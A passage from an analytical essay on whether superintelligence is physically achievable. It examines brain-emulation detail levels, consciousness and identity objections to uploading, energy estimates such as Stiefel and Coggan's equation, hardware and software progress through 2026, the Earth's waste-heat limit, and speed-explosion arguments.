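Two related objections are easier to answer. One is that the brain is analogue and computers are digital. A digital model can represent a continuous quantity to any precision, and it only needs steps smaller than the noise. A 16-bit number covering a range of 100 millivolts has steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings of brain tissue at tens of microvolts. The other objection is that the brain is a quantum computer. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum states in neurons decay within 10⁻¹³ seconds,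 about ten orders of magnitude faster than normal neural activity. Supporters of quantum theories of mind reply that something may protect these states, but so far there is no evidence that the brain depends on them.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome is a map of all the connections between the neurons in a nervous system. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that copying one would be enough to copy a mind. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond to each other and can switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs that act on them can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the connectome.

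Experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans* support this point. John White and his co-workers published a map of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, but researchers still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. In a study described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that researchers could not predict from the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their synapses.

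In Mandelbaum's view, this leaves two options. Either some parts of the mind depend on the brain's particular biology and can't be reproduced in any other material, or the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron. The second option, which he calls subneural functionalism, allows uploading in principle but takes away much of its appeal, because the lower the level, the more researchers have to measure and understand. He thinks an upload that had to copy every molecule would be infeasible to engineer even in the medium to long term.

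Mandelbaum is right that wiring alone is not enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom had already said so. They called it probably crucial to model all the effects of neuromodulators, and they included these chemicals from level 5 downwards. There is also a lot of room between a wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule. According to simulations they cite, dopamine from a single synapse can spread about 20 micrometres, and half of it is gone after about a tenth of a second. Suppose a model divides the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide and tracks 200 chemicals in each, updating them 100 times a second with 1,000 operations per update. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10¹² such cubes, so this comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is about thirty times the estimate for level 4, but hundreds of thousands of times less than the one for level 6. (It covers only the chemicals between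 cells, not what they do inside each neuron, and some may need a finer grid.)

Glial cells, which surround and support neurons, may also process information. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating them in the same detail as neurons would raise the memory needed at least tenfold. The computing power needed would rise much less, because glial signals take seconds rather than milliseconds.

None of these corrections comes close to level 10. But they could add up, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details an emulation needs as a central, unresolved question.

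### Emulation in late 2026

In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, made by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system. It has about 166,000 neurons and, according to a Gizmodo story summarised in BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*, 125 million connections. Researchers had already mapped the brain of a female fly.

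Mammalian brains have still been mapped only in tiny samples. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and those for zebrafish, mice and humans are as of 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | 166,000, including the nerve cord | Whole nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way |
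| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked |

The piece of mouse cortex is about 0.2 per cent of the animal's brain, and the human sample is less than a millionth of ours. Researchers are now working on mouse samples ten times as large. Software has made mapping much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping all the neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a baby fish. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

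Computing power is less of an obstacle. The same report estimates that simulating a simplified mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single graphics processor could do the arithmetic, but the largest available in 2025 had only 288 gigabytes of memory. If a human neuron took no more computation to simulate than a mouse neuron, a human brain would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is below the roadmap's figure for level 4. The estimate is so low because it treats each neuron as a single point or as five compartments, whereas the roadmap's level 5 uses about 10,000.

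Working models reproduce only a small part of what animals do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one model of the worm crawls in a realistic zigzag, and that models of the whole fly brain correctly predict which circuits control feeding and grooming. A zebrafish model holds its position in flowing water by sight alone, both in simulation and as a physical robot, even though it represents whole populations of neurons by their average activity. Researchers have also simulated networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these simulations are hardware tests and don't copy a particular brain, because no human wiring map exists.

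In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems went further by connecting a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the model's size as 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model is at about level 4 of the roadmap and leaves out much of the chemistry. The simulated fly walks, turns and cleans its antennae, but it cannot form memories because its synapses never change.

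A living fly can remember being rejected by a mate, but the simulated fly cannot learn. If uploads are to become more intelligent, this is a more serious problem than any fault in the simulated fly's walk. A human upload with fixed synapses could think very fast, but it could not build up expertise or remember yesterday's results. Reproducing plasticity requires knowing how each type of synapse changes with experience, and no wiring map contains those rules.

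Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a model works like the original. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and his co-authors (2026) connected a map of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and are only distantly related to flies. Enough training can therefore produce lifelike movement even with the wrong brain. The same caution applies to the simulated fly brains that, according to BriefTea, hobbyists have trained to play the video game *Doom*.

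*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and on doubts about whether this is useful or feasible. A model trained to match recordings is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense unless its internal workings also match the brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues draw a comparison with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

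The evidence doesn't yet show how much detail an upload needs. The fly models suggest that wiring and simple neurons can explain more about short, routine behaviour than one might expect, but they provide little evidence about learning or reasoning. The most direct test of scale separation would be to compare models of one animal at several levels of detail and see where performance stops improving, but nobody has done this yet.

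### Intelligence without experience

Uploading would let someone escape death only if the copy worked like the brain, was conscious, and was the same person. Only the first condition matters for predicting how intelligent uploads could become.

The most prominent recent argument against the second is in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. The paper argues that running a program can never produce experience.

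1. Physical processes are continuous and do not come divided into symbols.
2. To describe a process as a computation, someone must sort its physical states into a finite set of meaningful ones. In a chip, for example, one range of voltages becomes 0 and another becomes 1.
3. Only a being that already has experiences can do this sorting. Lerchner calls it the mapmaker.
4. Computation therefore depends on experience, and so cannot be what creates it.
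5. A computer can imitate the behaviour of a conscious being but cannot become conscious by running the right program. If an artificial system were ever conscious, this would be because of what it is physically made of and how.

He does not claim that only living things can be conscious, so the argument does not rule out a conscious machine of some other kind.

One serious reply to steps 2 and 3 is that a chip's circuits respond the same way to every voltage within a certain range, whether or not anyone is watching, so the physics already does much of the sorting of voltages into groups. People supply the labels "0" and "1", but swapping them would not change anything the chip does. Lerchner could answer that such groupings are not yet meanings. But then step 3 assumes that only beings with experiences can have meaningful states, which is a large part of what he is trying to prove.

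Chalmers has a different argument for conscious uploads, based on gradual uploading, which replaces neurons one at a time. If every replacement is perfect, your behaviour never changes. If your consciousness nevertheless disappeared, it would have to do so suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one tiny part had ended all your experience. In a gradual loss, you would at some stage have only a fraction of your former experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

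This doesn't answer Jones, because Chalmers assumes that perfect replacements are possible. He allows that they may have to copy parts smaller than neurons, and that no program could replace a neuron whose behaviour is not computable.

Chalmers and Lerchner disagree about whether an upload would have experiences, but the answer doesn't affect what it could do. Lerchner may be right that a simulated brain feels nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a valid proof is still valid if a simulated mathematician writes it. Lerchner's own work shows that experience and ability are separate questions, since he also co-authored *From AGI to ASI*, which treats superintelligent machines as a serious possibility.

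His proposed "abstraction barrier" concerns the ability to form new concepts. If that ability required experience, consciousness would matter for intelligence. But the barrier would not limit a faithful upload, which by definition says and does what its original might have. If the original could invent, explain and use a new concept, so could the upload, even if it felt nothing.

Mandelbaum argues that an upload without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If so, a billion uploaded intellects would solve nothing, because none of them would be motivated to start. He adds that nobody could fix this by giving them goals, since that would require understanding how the mind works, which uploading was meant to avoid.

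An upload could lack feelings in two ways, and only one would make it idle. If its makers left out the neuromodulators, it might well do nothing, but then it would be a bad copy, and the remedy would be to add more detail. If they included everything that affects behaviour, the upload would work whenever the original would have. Mandelbaum could still deny that it really wanted anything. That would matter a great deal to the ethics of creating it, but the upload would produce the same results.

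### Whose intelligence it would be

The identity objection is that uploading copies a person without moving them. In *The New Atlantis*, the physicist Mark Gubrud quotes the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who was sympathetic to transhumanism but concluded that uploading "will not preserve personal identity". Hopkins argues that people who speak of transferring a mind treat it as a soul that could leave one body and enter another, although most of them say they are materialists.

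Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed. Afterwards there are two people, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer, and it is natural to think that BioDave is the real Dave. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, which would be DigiDave if BioDave were gone. Some people find this unacceptable because it makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough to hesitate to try it.

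DigiDave would have the same abilities, and the same prospects of improving them, whether he was Dave or a newcomer with Dave's memories. But the distinction matters to people who hope to become superintelligent themselves by uploading, because if Hopkins is right, the upload would be someone else.

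## The energy and hardware a superintelligence would need

A machine can be physically possible and still need more electricity than any country generates, or more chips than anyone can make. Lloyd's limits are so far above present hardware that shortages of electricity or chips would slow the growth of intelligence long before the laws of physics did. Critics who argue from practical limits therefore have a better case than those who argue from the speed of light. But their case depends on how much computation intelligence requires, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

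### The Stiefel–Coggan equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need by multiplying four terms:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- E(brain) is the power consumption of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is the number of times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation.
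- G is the number of human brains the machine has to match.
- s is the number of times better than those brains it has to be.

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail.

1. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kilowatts, on hardware capable of 1.46 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second.
2. Stiefel and Coggan assume that a whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, and a human brain a thousand times as many again. In proportion, a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts.
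3. They divide this by the brain's 12 watts and get 9 × 10⁸.
4. The simulation took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times too slowly. They multiply by 30,000 to correct for this, and f comes to 2.7 × 10¹³.

The calculation uses 8 billion for G, because human achievements are collective, and 3 for s, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, several trillion times the generating capacity of the United States (1.2 × 10¹² watts). If the machine only has to beat a single brain, G is 1 and the result falls to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times US capacity.

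Stiefel and Coggan regard their value of f as a lower bound, because the simulation left out glial cells, much of the chemistry inside neurons and the changes in synapses that make learning possible. Their argument is about semiconductor chips. They do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that machines made of large organic molecules might do better. Coggan has kept working on that problem, most recently in Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*.

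Step 3 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, so f should be 6.75 × 10¹² and both results should be four times lower. The error hardly matters with numbers this large.

More importantly, the 12 watts cancel out. Stiefel and Coggan get f by dividing the simulation's power by the brain's power, then multiply f by the brain's power in their equation. The brain's efficiency therefore doesn't affect the answer, which is the power needed to run a Blue Brain simulation in real time, multiplied by G and s. The argument works only if an intelligent machine has to do as much computation as that simulation did.

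Stiefel and Coggan say it does. A car is different from an ox, they point out, but the work needed to pull a cart a given distance is the same for both. Yet that work depends on friction, and a cart on rails takes much less pulling than the same cart in mud. A Blue Brain simulation seems to have a lot of friction. Scaled up to a human brain and run in real time, it would need about 4 × 10²³ operations per second. By Landauer's principle, a 12-watt brain can erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits per second. The simulation would therefore perform about a hundred arithmetical operations for every bit the brain could possibly erase, and each operation discards many bits of its own. Most of its effort must go into describing ion channels and membranes, and only a little into what the brain uses them for. (This would not follow if the brain did most of its computing reversibly, but warm, noisy cells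 are an unlikely place for that.)

### Changing one term

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI risk, published a much lower estimate of the computation needed. Its investigator consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods, and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software.

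Suppose we account for this in f and leave the other terms unchanged. Stiefel and Coggan report that Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they were writing, performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ operations per second take about 12.5 kilowatts, and f is roughly 1,000. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts, though with less precise arithmetic, which would make f about 58.

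| Basis for f | f | Power to beat one brain | Power to beat 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, as published | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts | 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts |
| Blue Brain, division corrected | 6.75 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts | 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second on Frontier | 1,000 | 37 kilowatts | 3 × 10¹⁴ watts |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second on an H100 | 58 | 2.1 kilowatts | 1.7 × 10¹³ watts |

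At Frontier's efficiency, the power needed to beat one brain falls from 800 times the capacity of the United States to 37 kilowatts, the average consumption of about thirty American homes. That may not be enough, because nobody knows how to write the software and the estimate of 10¹⁵ may be far too low. But Stiefel and Coggan are still wrong to claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to a power demand orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial country.

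One of their own concessions is enough to undermine the argument. They allow that an emulation without precise biological detail might use a thousand times less energy, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. Once their division is corrected, a thousandfold saving lowers the power needed to beat one brain to about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of US capacity. That would be extremely expensive, but no longer impossible.

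Beating all 8 billion brains would still take 14 times US capacity with H100s, but there seems to be little reason to require that of a superintelligence. Stiefel and Coggan take s from the comparison with chimpanzees, and no human brain is three times as powerful as all chimpanzee brains combined. They also admit that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one. Genewein and colleagues' already demanding definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts. If G is 50,000 and s is still 3, the power needed is 1.9 gigawatts at Frontier's efficiency, or about 105 megawatts with H100s. For comparison, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to spend $500 billion on AI data centres with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts by 2029.

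### Intelligence built another way

The physicist Lawrence Krauss similarly argued in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity then used, while a brain needs about 10 watts. If computer efficiency doubled every three years, closing this trillionfold gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, answers that efficiency had been doubling about every 19 months, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. He then works out what Krauss must have assumed about the brain. The average computer in use at the time spent about 25 nanojoules on each operation, so 10 terawatts would pay for 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. Sandberg remarks that starting from an assumed number of operations and calculating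 the energy "will give you any answer you want". On H100s, the same 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 280 megawatts, some 36,000 times less than Krauss's figure. (Some of that drop comes from comparing a specialised chip with an average that included many old machines, and some from lower precision.)

Sandberg mainly argues that a machine need not use as much energy as a person to do the same mental task. Part of the saving comes from simpler models of neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity, while a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Chips designed for one kind of calculation can cut energy use by another factor of ten or a hundred.

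A larger saving comes from doing the task at a different level. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. The person has to read each item, hold it in mind, compare it with others and move it, using general-purpose machinery that evolved for other things. Sandberg thinks neurons could probably be wired to sort quickly, but conscious thought has no access to such a circuit.

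He also estimates how much information the brain has to erase. In one simple model of a neuron, each spike loses about one bit. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses 10¹¹ bits per second, and erasing them at Landauer's minimum would take less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and no real machine will come near it. It is about 24 orders of magnitude below Stiefel and Coggan's figure for beating one brain. We can't learn much from either number about what a well-designed intelligence would need, since both are based on what neurons do.

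In 2016 Sandberg could offer only narrow examples, such as a network that learned to recognise objects in a week, while a baby takes many months. The evidence is broader now. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are no more than a year behind the best models overall on several general tests. Such a card draws a few hundred watts, and the models don't simulate a brain.

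Stiefel and Coggan rule out this kind of evidence in advance. They do not count clever programs as solutions, and they hold that success in limited domains, including writing, does not prove human-level intelligence. That was a fair warning about the chatbots of 2023. But they also say that equivalent intelligence requires equivalent computational complexity, however intelligence is defined. If a machine outperformed every human expert at everything while doing less computation than a brain, they would apparently have to deny that it was intelligent. No result could then refute the energy equation, but we could no longer use it to predict what machines could do.

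Sandberg's reply is less helpful to people who want to be uploaded, because an upload has to do whatever computation its level of detail requires. Sandberg says that emulation makes sense mainly if nobody can build AI another way or if someone wants to preserve a particular brain. Based on the roadmap's estimates, one upload running at human speed on hardware as efficient as an H100 would need the following amounts of power.

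| Level of detail | Operations per second | Power with H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4: single neurons and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 700 kilowatts |
| 5: small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 7 gigawatts |
| Blue Brain, scaled up to a human brain | 4 × 10²³ | 300 gigawatts |
| 6: also neurotransmitters and metabolism | 10²⁵ | 7 terawatts |

At level 4, a data centre with rich owners could run uploads much faster than real time. At level 6, one upload would need almost six times the generating capacity of the United States. The experts at the Oxford workshop thought that success would require a level between 4 and 6, so energy is a serious objection to superintelligence through uploading, at least until hardware gets much better, but a poor objection to superintelligence in general.

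### Have chips stopped improving?

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that hardware would soon stop improving, that AI would stop improving soon afterwards, and that superintelligence is therefore a fantasy. He didn't try to estimate what a superintelligence would need.

Like the critics of uploading, Dettmers begins by saying that computation is physical. A computer has to bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed to combine information, but he says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. He gives the example of a processor's caches, the small memories close to its circuits. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because their data have further to travel. Memory now takes up nearly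 all the area of a chip. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but it would be useless because memory could not deliver data fast enough.

He then claims that the performance of graphics processors per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements: adding circuits for multiplying matrices, adding faster memory, and cutting the precision of the arithmetic from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. He expected the remaining gains, from better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

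This would be a problem for AI because, according to Dettmers, linear progress takes exponential resources. Each equal step forward needs several times as much computation as the one before. Exponential improvement in chips used to roughly offset this, so steady spending produced steady progress. If chips stop improving, each step will cost several times as much as the last, and Dettmers thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He also thought a superintelligence could not fix this by inventing better hardware or software, because chips and the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all large language models) are already close to their physical optimum.

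Dettmers is right that moving data constrains hardware, and this also limits how fast a single upload could run. But "physical optimum" is too strong. If Byrnes is right about the wires in today's chips, physics would allow them to use far less energy. Achieving that is an engineering problem, which is the kind of problem a superintelligence would be good at solving. Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for two brains if brains were any larger. Even if he is right, that limit comes from pregnancy and doesn't apply to data centres.

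Dan Fu, Together AI's vice president in charge of kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips), published a reply the same month, which the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. He points out that training leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running a trained model often uses less than 10 per cent. He thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest. He also notes that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest clusters, which have more than 100,000 processors each.

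Together AI sells computing power for AI, so it has an interest in persuading customers that more gains are to come. Its utilisation figures are still useful, but they support a smaller conclusion than Fu's. Going from 20 per cent to full use would be a fivefold gain, or a little over two doublings, and it could happen only once. Not all of the idle capacity is available either, because chips often sit idle waiting for data, which is what Dettmers complains about. A chip that could do 10¹⁹ operations per second but received too little data would also have very low utilisation, and better software could only partly help.

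### What happened in 2026

Dettmers's deadline falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so his forecast could still come true. But he also suspected that progress was already levelling off, and the evidence from 2026 is against that.

The most direct evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The figures all come from one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the probability that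 a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second.

The reason for the change is less clear. A LessWrong user suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power all at once. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its text sample was small.

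The catch-up explanation seems the most likely. It fits Fu's claim that models lag behind the hardware, and it would also mean that the new rate will not last, as Dettmers would expect. But loss measures only part of a model's ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, and warned that the curve leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

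Dettmers's claim that AI cannot do much to speed up its own development has fared worse. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace is fragile, because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

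### Hardware or software?

The cost of AI has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

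Roodman and Bye calculate that this is six times faster than the fall in the cost of computing. If they are comparing compound rates, computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year, and everything else contributes a factor of about 8.5. Most of that is presumably software, such as better training and smaller models that match larger ones. Some of it is pricing. The cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on another.

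These figures count against Stiefel and Coggan's assumption that the energy needed for intelligence is constant. They are less of a problem for Dettmers, because they show how cheaply a company can match last year's best models, while he was discussing the cost of going further.

On that question, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer some evidence. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Over six years, a factor of 3.7 is only about 24 per cent a year, which fits Dettmers's view that there is little left to gain from changing the transformer. But he seems to have overlooked how much could come from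 improving the text it learns from. (The largest of these models used 10¹⁹ operations in training, a tiny amount by current standards, so the proportions may be different for large ones.)

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for AI arithmetic at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. So manufacturers have made progress on the problem Dettmers considers most important, although he expected such gains to continue until 2026 or 2027.

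Much of the growth in computing power comes from making more chips. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, which are AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, so the average chip became about 1.2 times as powerful. Open Philanthropy's estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the same as one H100, so the third-quarter shipments had the raw computing power of about two million brains.

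| Gain | Size | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a given score | 13-fold a year | Mostly software, partly hardware and pricing |
| Training efficiency from data, 2019 to 2025 | 12-fold in total | Software |
| Training efficiency from models, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7-fold in total | Software |
| World capacity for 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6-fold a year | More chips and better chips |
| World capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold a year | More chips, better memory and better connections |
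| Computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments | Twofold in a quarter | 1.65 times as many chips, each 1.2 times as powerful |

Performance per dollar may still have peaked in 2018, since a more powerful chip may also be more expensive. And Dettmers is right that someone has to pay for the extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year in late 2026. At that rate, it would exceed the output of the US economy in less than five years. Spending cannot keep growing this fast into the 2030s, so progress will then have to come from better chips and software, or slow down.

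However, a slowdown in progress would not rule out superintelligence. Dettmers's argument requires progress to stop before machines surpass us, and he does not estimate how much computation surpassing us would take. Even if each step requires exponentially more resources, this would prevent superintelligence only if many steps remain.

### Waste heat

If money and chips were no obstacle, the next limit would be how fast the Earth can lose heat. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

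The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and radiates about as much, like a body at 255 K. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, warming such a body by one degree increases its radiation by 4σT³, or about 3.8 watts per square metre. Over the whole surface, this comes to 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts, so a new heat source of that size would warm the planet by about one degree if nothing else changed. In practice, warming puts more water vapour into the air and melts ice, both of which cause further warming, so about a third as much heat would probably be enough. That is roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, or about 30 times the power humanity uses today.

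Stiefel and Coggan's main estimate is more than ten billion times higher. A machine that used 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts on Earth would heat the surface to over 20,000 K, about four times as hot as the surface of the Sun.

If Open Philanthropy's estimate is right, however, H100 chips running on 6 × 10¹⁴ watts would match the raw computing power of about 860 billion human brains, over a hundred times the world's present population. The same power would run fewer than a hundred level 6 uploads, and only at human speed. So waste heat would not prevent a well-designed superintelligence, but it could rule out a large society of very detailed uploads.

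The heat limit would also end exponential growth on Earth early. If the power used for AI reached 10 gigawatts and then doubled every year, it would pass 6 × 10¹⁴ watts after 16 years. More efficient chips would let computing power grow for longer within the same limit. Solar panels would also help, since much of the sunlight they convert would have warmed the ground anyway.

Computers in space would not warm the Earth, but they would need enormous radiators. A flat panel at 300 K gives off about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a little over a square kilometre of panel. Radiating 6 × 10¹⁴ watts would take about 650,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Texas.

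## Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

With enough electricity and chips, engineers could run an upload much faster than a brain. Some futurists expect this to start a speed explosion, in which fast minds design faster computers and then move onto them. This loop would produce superhuman intelligence only if it continued long enough and speed made up for whatever else the minds lacked.

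### How long the loop could run

Yudkowsky's version from 1996, which Chalmers and Hutter both quote, starts with human engineers who double the speed of computers every two years. When machines as capable as those engineers take over, a doubling still takes two years of the machines' working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

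Physics allows only about 115 doublings in speed between 10¹⁶ operations per second, the upper end of common estimates for a brain, and Lloyd's limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram of matter. In theory, the loop would still take almost exactly four years to reach that limit, although the machines would have done 230 years of work by their own clocks.

Signals would become too slow long before that. By the 59th doubling, the machines would have to finish a two-year project in about a fifth of a nanosecond, less time than light takes to cross a computer ten centimetres wide. A mind as wide as a brain and as tightly connected would reach its limit even sooner, because the speed of light restricts it to about 2.5 million times human speed, or 21 doublings. It could go faster only by shrinking or by letting its parts run out of sync.

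Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the loop as a forecast. In a mailing list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) calls it an illustration of positive feedback and says it does not describe "a plausible situation", because nothing justifies assuming that the doublings continue forever. He also considers the scenario too pessimistic, because it includes gains in speed but not in intelligence.

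Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. But Solomonoff's equations describe a growing population of machines, each about as good as one human computer scientist. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that

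dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

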